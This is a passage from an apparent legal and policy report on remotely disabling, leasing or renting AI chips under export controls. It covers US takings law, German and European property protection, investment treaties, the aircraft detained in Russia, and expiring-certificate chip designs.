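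A physical intrusion can be a taking too. California had allowed union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this took the farmers' right to keep people out, and that the limited hours affected only the amount of compensation. But the Court said the government can usually require access for reasonable health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit. An export licence that requires audits would probably be lawful for similar reasons.

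If the government only restricts how owners use their property, courts usually apply the more flexible test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider three factors:

- **Economic impact.** A permanent shutdown destroys nearly all of a chip's value, which favours the owner.
- **Reasonable expectations when investing.** Export rules for AI chips change often, which favours the government. But a buyer may not have expected a rule that stops chips from working.
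- **The character of the government's action.** National security favours the government, though less so if the owner did nothing wrong.

A shutdown order does not clearly fit any of these categories. The government acquires nothing, and the owner keeps the chip. The command enters the owner's hardware, but under *Cedar Point* an isolated intrusion is an ordinary trespass rather than a taking. A rule that gave officials a permanent right to send commands to the chip would be closer to the organisers' right to enter farms.

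The strongest recent case for a chip owner seeking compensation is *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), which concerns bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster. In 2018, a federal agency classified them as illegal machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. The manufacturer, Slide Fire, says it destroyed more than 85,000, worth between $350 and $1,200 each. In June 2026, the US Court of Federal Claims rejected the government's argument that it had not physically taken anything. The court allowed the manufacturer's claim to proceed, along with a claim for the cost of destroying the devices, but has not yet decided whether the government must pay.

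By then the US Supreme Court had struck down the bump-stock rule because the devices were not machine guns under the statute. In 2021, while the rule still stood, the Federal Circuit had rejected other owners' claims, reasoning that their property rights did not protect them from a valid interpretation of an existing ban. A chip owner's claim could similarly depend on whether the government was enforcing an existing ban or creating a new one.

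The technical design may also matter. If the order requires the vendor to install firmware that permanently ruins the chips, the owner can compare itself to Slide Fire. If the chips stop working but the vendor could unlock them, the government will call the order a restriction on use. That distinction becomes hard to defend if nobody intends to unlock them.

### Lost permission to trade

The government would rely on cases in which courts denied compensation for losses caused by trade restrictions. In May 1994, President Clinton banned imports of Chinese munitions, and officials revoked permits that importers already held. The importers sought compensation in *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996) and lost. The Federal Circuit held that they could not reasonably have relied on permits that the government could revoke at any time. It had reached the same result in *Mitchell Arms, Inc.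 v. United States* (1993), where an importer of Yugoslav assault rifles already had a contract to sell them.

The Federal Circuit applied similar reasoning to equipment in *American Pelagic Fishing Co. v. United States* (2004). Congress had cancelled the fishing permits for a company's ship, and a lower court found that this was a taking. The Federal Circuit reversed because owning the ship did not include the right to fish in the waters the permits covered.

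But the fishing company could still use its working ship for other purposes, whereas a disabled chip can't compute for anyone. The owner's right to run programs on its own computer also comes from owning it, not from a permit. Permanently disabling chips that reached Germany lawfully therefore looks more like destruction than the loss of a permit. The government would have a better argument if the chips had left America under a licence that allowed it to suspend their use.

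Smuggled chips are different because even an honest buyer could be denied compensation if a statute made the chips subject to forfeiture. The owner of a yacht lost for this reason in *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974). Officials seized the yacht after finding marijuana on board, and the US Supreme Court held that the company that had leased it out was not entitled to compensation, even though it knew nothing about the drugs.

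Disabling a cloud company's chips would also cost its tenants and lenders money. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and one of the company's customers lost a valuable supply contract. In *Omnia v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused the customer compensation because its loss was only a consequence of the requisition. Tenants would probably be refused compensation for the same reason. A lender with a lien on the chips has a stronger argument, because the Court held in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the government had to pay suppliers after making their liens on unfinished boats unenforceable.

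### Foreign owners

The German company may not be able to claim compensation under American law. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, foreigners can claim for property taken in the United States and Americans can claim for property taken abroad, but a foreigner whose property was abroad must show "substantial connections" to the United States.

That rule comes from *Atamirzayeva v. United States* (2008). Zoya Atamirzayeva, an Uzbek citizen, alleged that in 1999 the US embassy in Tashkent told local authorities to demolish her cafeteria next door, and that embassy officials watched them do it. The Federal Circuit dismissed her claim because she had alleged no connection to the United States.

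She had relied on *Turney v. United States* (1953), whose facts closely resemble those of a chip dispute. After the Second World War, a Philippine company run by two American veterans acquired surplus equipment from an air depot. The surplus included classified radar that the US Air Force had left by mistake. One of the veterans proposed selling the radar to the Chinese Nationalist air force. At the United States' request, the Philippine government banned exports of all the surplus, and the company eventually returned the radar. The Court of Claims held that the United States had taken the radar, even though another government had imposed the ban, because the ban put "irresistible pressure" on the company.

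*Turney* remains a precedent, so a foreign company with strong American ties may be able to claim compensation. The German buyer bought its chips from a Californian vendor, but one purchase may not be a substantial connection. American shareholders or a data centre in Texas would strengthen its claim. The Malaysian company has almost no connection to the United States. If the chips themselves were in Texas, their German owner could claim more easily. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that a Russian company was entitled to compensation for two ships that were under construction in America when the government took them.

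*Zoya's Standing Problem, or, When Should the Constitution Follow the Flag?* criticises courts for using the connection test to dismiss cases that may have nothing to do with national security. A chip case does concern national security, which creates further obstacles. *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism*, from the Congressional Research Service, found that courts had rejected every takings claim over frozen foreign assets, although some judges had warned about freezes that last too long. Courts can also decline to decide foreign-policy questions that they think belong to the president or Congress.

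### European protection of property

The United States has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, so the German owner can't invoke it against an American order. The owner could invoke the Convention if a German authority ordered the shutdown or enforced the American order.

The Convention's first protocol protects the property of "every natural or legal person", including foreign companies. Under the protocol, a state that deprives an owner of property must normally pay an amount reasonably related to its value. If it instead controls how the owner uses the property, it must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights, and compensation is only one factor in that balance.

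The European Court of Human Rights has often treated even severe measures as controls on the use of property. In *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005), Ireland had impounded an aircraft that a Turkish airline was leasing from Yugoslavia's national carrier, under European rules that implemented UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. The airline had done nothing wrong and lost about three years of a four-year lease, but the Court found no violation. It presumed that Ireland had respected the Convention, because Ireland had done only what European law required and that law protected rights to an equivalent standard. Germany could rely on the same presumption if EU law left it no choice about disabling chips, but not if it was merely helping to enforce American law.

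In an earlier case, *AGOSI v United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could keep 1,500 smuggled gold coins even though a German company still owned them and had asked for them back. Two men had bought the coins from the company with a cheque that bounced, and British customs officers caught them smuggling the coins into England. The court ruled this way partly because the company had been able to challenge Britain's decision in court. A chip owner would therefore have a better claim if it had no fair chance to show that its chips were not smuggled.

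German constitutional law defines expropriation narrowly. Under article 14 of the Basic Law, the state may expropriate property only under a statute that provides for compensation. In 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state expropriates property only if it acquires the property for itself or someone else. An order to disable chips transfers no property, so it would count as a limit on ownership instead.

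Such a limit can still be unconstitutional without compensation. The 2016 case concerned Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations after the Fukushima accident. The court upheld the closures but required a remedy for some of the electricity that the companies could no longer produce, and for investments they had made after the government extended the stations' operating lives in 2010. Germany agreed in 2021 to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. A company that bought chips after German officials had approved their use could make a similar argument.

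### Investment treaties

Investment treaties often let a foreign company take a state to arbitration instead of relying on the state's courts. Most cover indirect expropriation, in which the owner keeps the property but loses most of its value or use. America's 2012 model treaty lists factors for identifying indirect expropriation that closely follow those in *Penn Central*. Under the model, non-discriminatory regulation to protect public welfare is not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances".

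In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a Canadian company challenged California's ban on a petrol additive made with its methanol. The arbitrators rejected the claim because the ban applied generally and served a public purpose, and because the state had never promised not to introduce such a ban. A government could use the same defence for a rule that disables all smuggled chips, but a rule that disables only chips rented to subsidiaries of Chinese companies would be harder to describe as non-discriminatory.

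Many treaties also have an exception for essential security interests, and some let the state judge for itself what those interests require. The exception doesn't always cover the whole measure. India cited military and other needs when it cancelled a contract giving the company Devas access to satellite spectrum. In *CC/Devas v. India* (2016), the arbitrators held that security justified taking back 60% of the spectrum, and that India had expropriated the investors' interest in the rest. By analogy, evidence that 2,000 chips were smuggled might not justify disabling the 8,000 that stayed where they were supposed to be.

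The German company would probably never get to make these arguments, because treaties usually protect only investments in the territory of the state being sued. In *Canadian Cattlemen v. United States* (2008), ranchers lost access to the American market when the United States closed its border over mad cow disease. The arbitrators dismissed their claims because their herds and businesses were in Canada. Similarly, a German company with chips in Germany has no investment in the United States that an American order could expropriate.

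Germany and the United States don't have a modern investment treaty. Their 1954 friendship treaty requires compensation for property taken in either country, but a German company can't bring a claim under it to arbitration and would need Germany to take up the case.

### When the host state acts against the vendor

The vendor could also be the one seeking compensation. If China seized chips that a Californian vendor had leased to a data centre there, this would be a direct expropriation, because the vendor would still own the chips. Chinese law entitles foreign investors to fair and reasonable compensation, but the United States and China have no investment treaty, so the vendor would have to rely on Chinese courts, diplomacy or insurance, unless it had invested through a subsidiary in a country that has a suitable treaty with China. Leasing companies had similar difficulties over aircraft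 kept in Russia after 2022 (discussed under leasing).

A vendor that has sold its chips has much less to lose, because if China seizes them, it takes the buyer's property. The sale may not even count as an investment. In *Global Trading v. Ukraine* (2010), arbitrators dismissed a claim by American companies that had contracted to sell poultry to Ukraine, because they found that an ordinary sale was not an investment.

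If China only forbids the vendor to disable chips it has sold, the vendor loses a contractual power over someone else's property. That power has no obvious market value, and the vendor keeps the sale price. A ban on charging for software or support would do more harm, because the vendor would lose income that it could calculate.

### What the owner might recover

Suppose the government suspends the 8,000 chips for 30 days while it investigates. At $3 per chip per hour, the owner loses rent of:

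8,000 × 720 × $3 = $17.28 million

If the government disables them permanently, compensation would normally depend on what the chips were worth just before the order, not on what the owner originally paid. At the used price of $15,000, less $500 for parts, the loss is:

8,000 × $14,500 = $116 million

The table covers cases where the owner did nothing wrong and has the right to sue. In the German column, a German authority gives the order.

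| Order | United States | Germany and the European Convention | Investment treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day suspension | Probably nothing, if a court treats it as a restriction on use | Probably nothing, if the owner can challenge it promptly | Probably nothing |
| Permanent shutdown under a new rule | A serious claim for up to $116 million, but untested | Some compensation likely if the burden is disproportionate | Possible, unless the security exception applies |
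| Permanent shutdown under a rule known before purchase | Probably nothing | Weak claim | Weak claim |

A government that suspends the use of chips for a long time may have to compensate their owner. The US Supreme Court held in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) that a 32-month freeze on building was not automatically a taking, but land keeps its value better than chips do. After 32 months, the owner might get back chips that few customers wanted to rent. If a court strikes down a permanent order, the government can't necessarily avoid paying by arguing that the order was only temporary. The US Court of Federal Claims rejected that argument in the bump-stock case, where the manufacturer also claims that the ban made its patents useless.

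A rule that buyers know about is cheaper for the state because they can factor it into the price. A buyer that saw a 10% chance of a total loss would pay at most $27,000 for a $30,000 chip, which would save it $24 million on 8,000 chips. If the state later paid full compensation, the buyer would be paid for a risk that the discount had already covered.

In *A & D Auto Sales*, the Federal Circuit explained that a restriction can become part of an owner's title if it existed before the owner acquired the property, but not if it came later. The restriction probably has to be specific. Every buyer of an AI chip knows that export controls may change, but doesn't necessarily know that the government can switch the chip off. The Supreme Court also held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), a case about land, that buying property after a rule takes effect doesn't automatically defeat a claim for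 compensation. If a shutdown rule came into force between the two sales in the example, the German company would still have a better claim for its 8,000 chips than the Malaysian company for its 2,000.

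## Leasing chips or selling access instead

Most of the vendor's difficulties in the example arise because it sold the chips. If it had leased all 10,000 to the German company, it would still own them and could claim them back from almost anyone who had them, including companies that never agreed to its terms.

### What changes when the vendor keeps ownership

A vendor that leases its chips still owns them, so a rule that they must stay in one data centre limits how the customer may use the vendor's property, rather than what owners may do with their own, as it would after a sale. If the customer moves the chips or stops sending reports, the vendor can end the lease, provided its terms allow this, and demand the chips back without having to prove its losses from each missing report. When the lease expires, the customer must return every chip or explain where it is. The vendor may also keep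 its patent rights, because patent exhaustion depends on a sale.

Leasing makes resale riskier for the buyer, because a lessee generally can't sell chips it doesn't own. Under English and Malaysian law, even someone who buys leased chips in good faith usually gets no title. Under the UCC, the buyer gets at most the remainder of the lease, unless the lessee deals in goods of that kind and the buyer purchases in the ordinary course of business. That exception makes it riskier for a vendor to lease chips to a cloud company that also sells hardware.

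German law protects buyers more, because its protection for good-faith buyers extends to leased chips. Grossly negligent buyers don't qualify, so a company that bought 2,000 chips, worth $60 million new, without asking for proof of ownership would struggle to show good faith.

If the Malaysian company did not become the owner, the vendor can sue it for the chips or their value, even if the company didn't know about the lease. A shell company in the middle wouldn't defeat this claim unless someone in the chain bought the chips in a country that protects good-faith buyers. The vendor still has to find the chips, so it needs attestation and audits as much as a seller does.

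### What the customer can still insist on

A vendor that leases out its chips isn't entitled to switch them off just because it still owns them. The company that lost the German battery case was a lessor. German law obliges a lessor to keep the leased item usable for the whole term, which is hard to reconcile with disabling it before the lease has validly ended. In American law, a lease includes an implied promise that the lessor won't interfere with the lessee's use. The rules on standard terms and unfair contracts cover leases as well as sales.

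English courts can sometimes grant a lessee relief from forfeiture, which is a second chance after a breach. In *On Demand v Gerson* (2002), a lessor ended a company's leases of video equipment after the company went into receivership, and the House of Lords held that the company could seek relief. But in *Celestial Aviation v Paramount Airways* (2010), the High Court refused relief to an airline that had fallen behind on its rent, because its leases covered only part of the aircraft's useful lives. A customer with a short lease of chips would be in much the same position as the airline.

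### When a lease is really a sale

A vendor can't become a lessor just by retitling its sale contract, as ELFA, the American leasing industry's trade association, warns its members. Some "leases" are sales on credit, in which the customer pays in instalments and the supposed lessor has only a security interest. ALI and NCCUSL's *Official Comments to Article 1* says the UCC has detailed rules for distinguishing leases from these sales because the question had caused "considerable confusion in the courts".

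Those rules are in section 1-203. In New York's version, New York State Senate's *Lease Distinguished From Security Interest* (2014), the answer depends on the facts of each case, but certain deals always count as sales on credit. The code published by the Iowa Legislature contains the same test. The customer must owe rent for the whole term with no right to cancel, and at least one of these must also be true:

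- The lease lasts at least as long as the goods' remaining economic life.
- The customer has to renew for the rest of that life, or has to become the owner.
- The customer may renew for the rest of that life for little or no extra money.
- The customer may become the owner for little or no extra money.

In all four cases, the lessor can't expect to get back anything of value. The parties' intentions don't matter. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a case under Iowa law about a beverage cart that the customer could buy for $1 at the end of the lease. The court held that the deal was a sale with a security interest, and rejected the lessor's argument that the parties had intended a lease.

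Under the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, a lease isn't a disguised sale merely because the rent is worth as much as the goods. FindLaw's *Lease Distinguished From Security Interest* adds that an option to buy at the fair market price at the time doesn't count as a nominal one. A vendor can therefore recover the full price of a chip through rent and remain its owner, as long as it can expect to get the chip back with some useful life left.

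### Two leases of one chip

Suppose a $30,000 chip has an economic life of six years, and the vendor offers two leases that the customer can't cancel. One lasts three years, after which the customer returns the chip. The other lasts five years, after which the customer may buy the chip for $1. Under either lease, the customer breaks the reporting condition after two years, and the vendor ends the lease. The table leaves out interest and legal costs.

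| | Three years, then return | Five years, then purchase for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | $700 | $640 |
| Total payments | $25,200 | $38,401 |
| Status under section 1-203 | True lease | Sale with a security interest |
| Rent left after 24 months | $8,400 | $23,040 |
| If the chip is then worth $15,000 | The vendor takes it back, and can claim rent it loses before it finds a new customer | The vendor sells it, keeps the $15,000 and can claim the other $8,040 |
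| If the chip is then worth $25,000 | The vendor takes it back and keeps all its value | The vendor sells it, keeps $23,040 and pays the customer $1,960 |

Under the five-year deal, the vendor can use its claim to the chip only to collect what it is owed. It must file a public notice of its security interest, or a later lender or a bankruptcy trustee may have a better claim. Cautious lessors file one even for a true lease, in case a court decides the deal is not a true lease.

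The weak point of the three-year lease is the estimate that the chip's economic life is six years. A court looks at what the parties could reasonably have expected when they signed, and AI chips age quickly. *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, assumes that users replace their chips every three to four years. If a court took three years as the economic life, the three-year lease would be a disguised sale as well. The vendor could answer that a chip can still earn rent from less demanding customers after its first user replaces it, and could produce prices for older chips as evidence. A two-year lease would be safer, as would a right to cancel, which takes the deal outside the automatic test.

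### If the customer becomes insolvent

The distinction matters most in bankruptcy. An American company in Chapter 11 that holds chips under a true lease must either remedy its defaults and keep performing the lease or give up the chips. While it decides, it must generally pay the rent that falls due from the 60th day of the case. The automatic stay prevents the lessor from repossessing the chips, but the lessor can ask the court to lift it.

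In a case before the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Alaska, the lessor ABCO asked its bankrupt customer, Sankey, for monthly payments of $4,618, proof of insurance and access to count the leased equipment. If Sankey did not comply, ABCO wanted the bankruptcy stay lifted. A chip lessor could make the same requests, and the count would serve as an audit. Sankey replied that the leases were disguised sales, arguing that returning the equipment to Washington State would cost so much that any sensible lessee would buy it instead.

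Section 1-203 supports that kind of argument, because an option price is nominal if it is lower than the predictable cost of not using the option. If removing, testing and shipping back a chip costs $400, an option to buy it for $300 makes the lease a sale. The chip then belongs to the bankruptcy estate, and the vendor is a creditor.

German courts generally treat an equipment lease as a rental contract, and they give more weight to formal ownership. The five-year deal would probably count as a hire purchase, in which the seller keeps title until the last payment. Under either deal, if the administrator doesn't continue the contract, the vendor can usually take its chips out of the estate. Once someone has filed for insolvency proceedings, section 112 of the Insolvency Code bars a lessor from ending the lease over rent that was already overdue or because the customer's finances have worsened.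 The section doesn't mention missing reports, so the vendor might still be able to end the lease over those. Before proceedings open, the court can also order owners to leave equipment the business needs in place.

The lender in the example would lose its security. Under German law, a bank that never takes possession of chips can't acquire them as security from a company that doesn't own them, even if the bank acted in good faith. The 8,000 chips in Germany, worth $120 million at the used price, would go back to the vendor.

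### The aircraft that stayed in Russia

Owning goods is worth less when the government of the country where they are won't let them leave. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, foreign leasing companies terminated their leases with Russian airlines and demanded their aircraft back. In March a Russian minister announced, "The aircraft are staying here" (quoted in Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Billions up in the air*). Russian authorities detained more than 400 of the aircraft, according to Clifford Chance (2025), a law firm that represented some of the owners.

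The owners claimed on their insurance, and six groups of claims went to trial together in London, covering 147 aircraft and 16 separate engines insured for more than $4.5 billion. The insurers disagreed about why the aircraft had not been returned. Those covering ordinary risks would have to pay if the airlines had kept the aircraft for commercial reasons, and those covering war risks would have to pay if the Russian government was responsible. In *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025), the High Court found that the owners lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when Russia banned their export, so the war-risk insurers had to pay.

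The largest claimant was AerCap, an Irish company seeking roughly $2 billion for 116 aircraft and 15 engines. It won just over $1 billion, according to Claims Journal's *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling* (2026). With earlier payments, its insurance recoveries totalled nearly $2.5 billion (Atlas Magazine's *Leasing companies win lawsuit over aircraft stranded in Russia* (2025)). Few owners recovered aircraft. Dubai Aerospace Enterprise had got back three of its 22, according to the full judgment, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025). Most of the aircraft in the case were still carrying passengers in Russia in June 2025, according to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025).

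Browne Jacobson's *Russian aviation dispute* reports that two other large lessors, Avolon and BOC Aviation, settled with various insurers in Ireland. In March 2026, the English Court of Appeal let the war-risk insurers appeal on all their grounds and ordered a five-day hearing. One ground is that the aircraft were not a total loss, partly because the owners might have sold them in a settlement, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims* (2026). In May, Chubb and Fidelis, which had paid AerCap, tried and failed to recover about $340 million (Corry, 2026, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*). In another dispute, reinsurers argue that Russian law prevents the lessors from claiming directly under the airlines' own insurance, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*.

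A chip vendor that leased to a data centre in China could end up in the same position, with good title and a validly terminated lease but no way to recover the chips. It would need insurance against government seizure, and separate cover against a customer hiding the chips. If the vendor disabled the chips itself, its insurer would probably argue that the vendor had caused its own loss.

Chips would be harder to recover than aircraft in some ways. An aircraft has a registration number, and its owner may be able to have it seized if it lands abroad. Chips can stay in one building while in use. A customer could lease 150,000 of them for $4.5 billion, at $30,000 each, and every one would be small enough to hide. Chips would also lose much of their value in the three years that the aircraft owners waited for a judgment.

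But a manufacturer can build a chip that needs its permission to keep working, whereas the aircraft kept flying after their leases ended. This gives a chip lessor some leverage even if no local court will help it. Using that leverage in China, though, would risk the sanctions and criminal charges described earlier.

### Selling computing power instead of chips

A vendor has more control if it keeps the chips in a data centre it runs and rents out their computing power over the internet. The customer never receives the chips, so it can't smuggle them. The vendor knows where they are without asking for reports and can inspect them at any time. It can cut a customer off by closing an account on its own computers. This doesn't interfere with anything the customer possesses and isn't normally a computer crime, though destroying or withholding the customer's data might be.

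The vendor still has to find out who is using the chips. In a Carnegie Endowment article, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) warns that customers can hide behind shell companies, disguise their internet addresses and spread a large job across several data centres. Cloud providers are technically able to monitor what customers run, but they generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy.

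Cloud contracts usually give providers broad power to suspend customers. In January 2021, Amazon's cloud business suspended the social network Parler over violent posts. Parler argued that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice, but a federal court in Seattle refused to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because the contract also allowed immediate suspension for breaches. A chip vendor would probably have to wait much longer for permission to disable hardware it had sold.

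The law limits a provider's freedom to cut off access, however. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2006 that providing software online is essentially a lease, even though the customer never has the hardware. The provider must therefore keep the service usable, and a German court can strike out a standard clause that lets the provider suspend it for trivial reasons. If the customer becomes insolvent, the rules on ongoing contracts may also prevent the provider from cutting off access over old debts.

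Customers depend heavily on such a provider because their data and trained models are on its machines. A fair suspension clause would list the grounds, give notice unless there is an urgent risk, and let the customer retrieve its data after the computing stops. The EU's Data Act lets customers switch providers on at most two months' notice and gives them at least 30 days after the switch to retrieve their data.

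### Duties under the remote-access rule

Under the November 2026 rule, a vendor that rents out chips abroad takes on duties its customer would otherwise have. It must vet its customers' owners and, above the threshold, get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security to serve Chinese companies.

Tan describes two deals that far exceed that threshold, both legal when he wrote in May 2026. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If they perform like Nvidia's B200, their combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, whose combined TPP is about 45 times the threshold.

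The rule does not appear to cover chips that have never left the United States. A vendor could therefore face fewer restrictions if it rents Chinese customers access to chips in Texas rather than Malaysia. Other export rules, such as those on support for foreign military intelligence, would still apply. The Remote Access Security Act, the bill mentioned earlier, would let the government restrict both kinds of rental.

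### Proposals to rent rather than sell

In an August 2025 commentary republished by CNAS, RAND proposed that the United States stop selling AI chips to China and rent out access to them instead. American cloud companies would buy and keep the chips so they could end access if a threat arose. RAND argued that this would bring in money from both the sale to the cloud company and the rent, and would make every renewal a chance to negotiate.

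In Malaysia and the four other countries where BIS fears smuggling, the November rule already exempts only American-headquartered groups from the licence requirement. A Malaysian customer may therefore find it easier to rent from an American cloud company than to buy chips.

Supporters of stricter controls object that China wants the computing power and doesn't need to own the chips to get it. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. Tan points out that renting lets American intelligence agencies legally collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and lets the United States threaten to cut off access later. But a customer that has already trained and downloaded a model keeps it, so cutting off access only limits what the customer can do next.

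Cloud providers would have to do most of the customer vetting, and Tan warns that the expense could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. That risk is smaller for now because, as he notes, China has few AI chips to spare for export. He suggests checking only customers above a certain size, which would keep costs down.

**Financing.** In the example, selling the 10,000 chips brings the vendor $300 million at once. Leasing them for three years at $700 a month brings in:

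10,000 × $700 × 12 = $84 million a year, or $252 million in total

The vendor also gets the chips back. If they are worth $12,000 each by then, they add $120 million, but if newer models have cut their value to $6,000, they add $60 million. The vendor bears that risk and has to borrow more. It could instead sell the chips to a leasing company or an American cloud provider, as RAND proposes, but that company would own them, and the vendor would again depend on a contract.

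*How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (Brookings, 2025) argues that depriving China of American chips will speed up its own chip industry. *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* (CNAS, 2025) replies that sales are unlikely to keep China dependent for long either. This weakens the case for selling chips but doesn't show that renting them out would slow Chinese chipmakers.

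A dominant vendor that refused to sell at all might also break antitrust law. The United Shoe Machinery Corporation leased its most important machines to American shoemakers and would not sell them. In 1953 a federal court found that its leases helped it maintain a monopoly, and ordered it to offer the machines for sale too. IBM accepted a similar duty for its computers in a 1956 settlement. A vendor that leased only where the risk of smuggling was high would have a better justification, particularly if export rules required leasing.

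**Sovereignty.** Other countries may resent American control over data centres on their soil, and Tan expects them to lose revenue from Chinese customers. The November rule puts more pressure on them, because the Commerce Department says it will consider import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion. A provider can offer notice periods, local data storage and the option to settle disputes in local courts. These terms protect a customer from an arbitrary shutdown but not from one required by American law, which RAND's proposal is meant to make possible. A government that wants computing power nobody abroad can cut off will still prefer to own its chips.

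## Licensed capacity and expiring certificates

A vendor can also sell a chip outright but control the permissions it needs to work fully. With licensed capacity, the buyer pays separately to use some of the chip's features or its full speed. With an expiring certificate, the chip stops or slows down when a signed, time-limited permission runs out. An owner can escape a remote command by unplugging the network cable, but a chip that needs a new certificate every few months cannot get one while disconnected, so it will stop or slow down when its current one expires.

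### Paying to unlock built-in capacity

Intel offered a service called On Demand for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Customers could turn on extra features by buying a one-time licence or paying by use. The circuits for these features, such as accelerators for encryption and data analysis, were already in the processor when it left the factory. On Lenovo's servers, customers ordered an upgrade as they would a spare part and installed an activation key. IBM has long sold mainframes on similar terms, with spare processors that customers pay to switch on permanently or for a limited time.

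Intel seems to have dropped the idea. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* found that On Demand was missing from the newer Xeon 6 processors, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* concluded that Intel had abandoned it. An earlier Intel scheme, which sold codes to unlock part of a desktop processor, also failed. TechRadar explains that buyers generally expect full use of the hardware they paid for.

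An AI chip vendor could use the same model to enforce its conditions. Suppose it sells a chip that runs at 70% of full speed and licenses the other 30% only to owners who send monthly reports. An owner who stops reporting loses the licensed 30%, and a lender can still count on the remaining 70%. But a smuggler who took 2,000 of these chips would still have the computing power of 1,400 chips at full speed.

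### How an expiring certificate works

The most detailed public design is by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, who calls it offline licensing. Petrie's "licences" are small signed files, called certificates here to distinguish them from legal licences. Each contains a chip's identity number, a serial number for the certificate and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. (A clock cycle is the basic tick of a processor.) The process has five steps:

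1. **Issue.** The owner sends the chip's identity number to a regulator, which signs a certificate with its secret key.
2. **Check.** When the chip starts, it verifies its firmware and looks for a stored certificate. The signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The certificate must name this chip, and its serial number must be higher than that of any certificate the chip has already used.
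3. **Count.** The chip permanently records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down with each cycle.
4. **Expiry.** At zero, the chip halts and looks for another certificate.
5. **Renewal.** If it finds one, it carries on. Otherwise it reports an error and refuses to compute.

Petrie's sample certificate allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, it would last:

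10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days

A certificate for 90 days of continuous use would have to allow about 1.3 × 10^16 cycles. Counting cycles removes the need for a clock that the owner can't set back. But it measures running time instead of calendar time, so a chip doesn't use up its allowance while it is switched off.

In Petrie's basic design, a chip that loses power loses the time left on its current certificate. A power cut on day 10 of a 90-day certificate would waste 80 days. The chip may also have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for recording used certificates. If each certificate takes one bit and the chip has 100, six years of 90-day certificates would use about 25. That leaves 75 for restarts, or about one a month.

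A data centre would want spare certificates on site in case of power cuts, but a smuggler could stockpile them too. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more only after the chip has signed a report showing that it used the earlier ones.

The system depends on a few secret keys. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue certificates for every chip, and anyone who stole the manufacturer's key could sign firmware that skips the check. A flaw in one firmware version would also remain exploitable on every chip whose owner had not installed a later version.

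### What exists and what is proposed

Petrie said the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features, and estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. The firmware would still be vulnerable to physical attacks, but these might be too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips.

A later proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a security system called FlexHEG that could enforce rules about what a chip computes as well as whether it runs. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets out the system's main parts: a separate "guarantee processor" that checks the rules, and a secure enclosure that protects it from tampering. The paper considers adding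 these to new chips, retrofitting existing ones, or changing only the firmware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that chips disable themselves if their licence expires or someone moves them without permission, but presents this as a way to reduce smuggling, not as perfect security.

Nvidia has already sold products with narrower limits. In 2021 it limited some gaming cards to about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Its vGPU software, which divides a chip between virtual machines, borrows licences from a server for a set period and runs more slowly without one.

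| System | What it limits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intel On Demand | Selected processor features | Sold, apparently discontinued |
| Nvidia's mining limit | Speed on one kind of work | Sold, but one driver removed it by mistake |
| Nvidia vGPU licences | Software that shares a chip | In use |
| Petrie's offline licensing | The whole chip | Design on paper |
| FlexHEG | The whole chip and what it computes | Set of design options |

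### Whether the firmware is sold or licensed

The firmware inside a chip is a copyrighted program. If the chip's owner owns that copy of the firmware, it can generally run the copy and resell it with the chip. If the owner only has a licence, the vendor may be able to enforce the licence's limits through copyright, which binds people who never signed a contract. The vendor could then have a claim against the Malaysian company, even where patent exhaustion blocks a patent claim and lack of privity blocks a contract claim.

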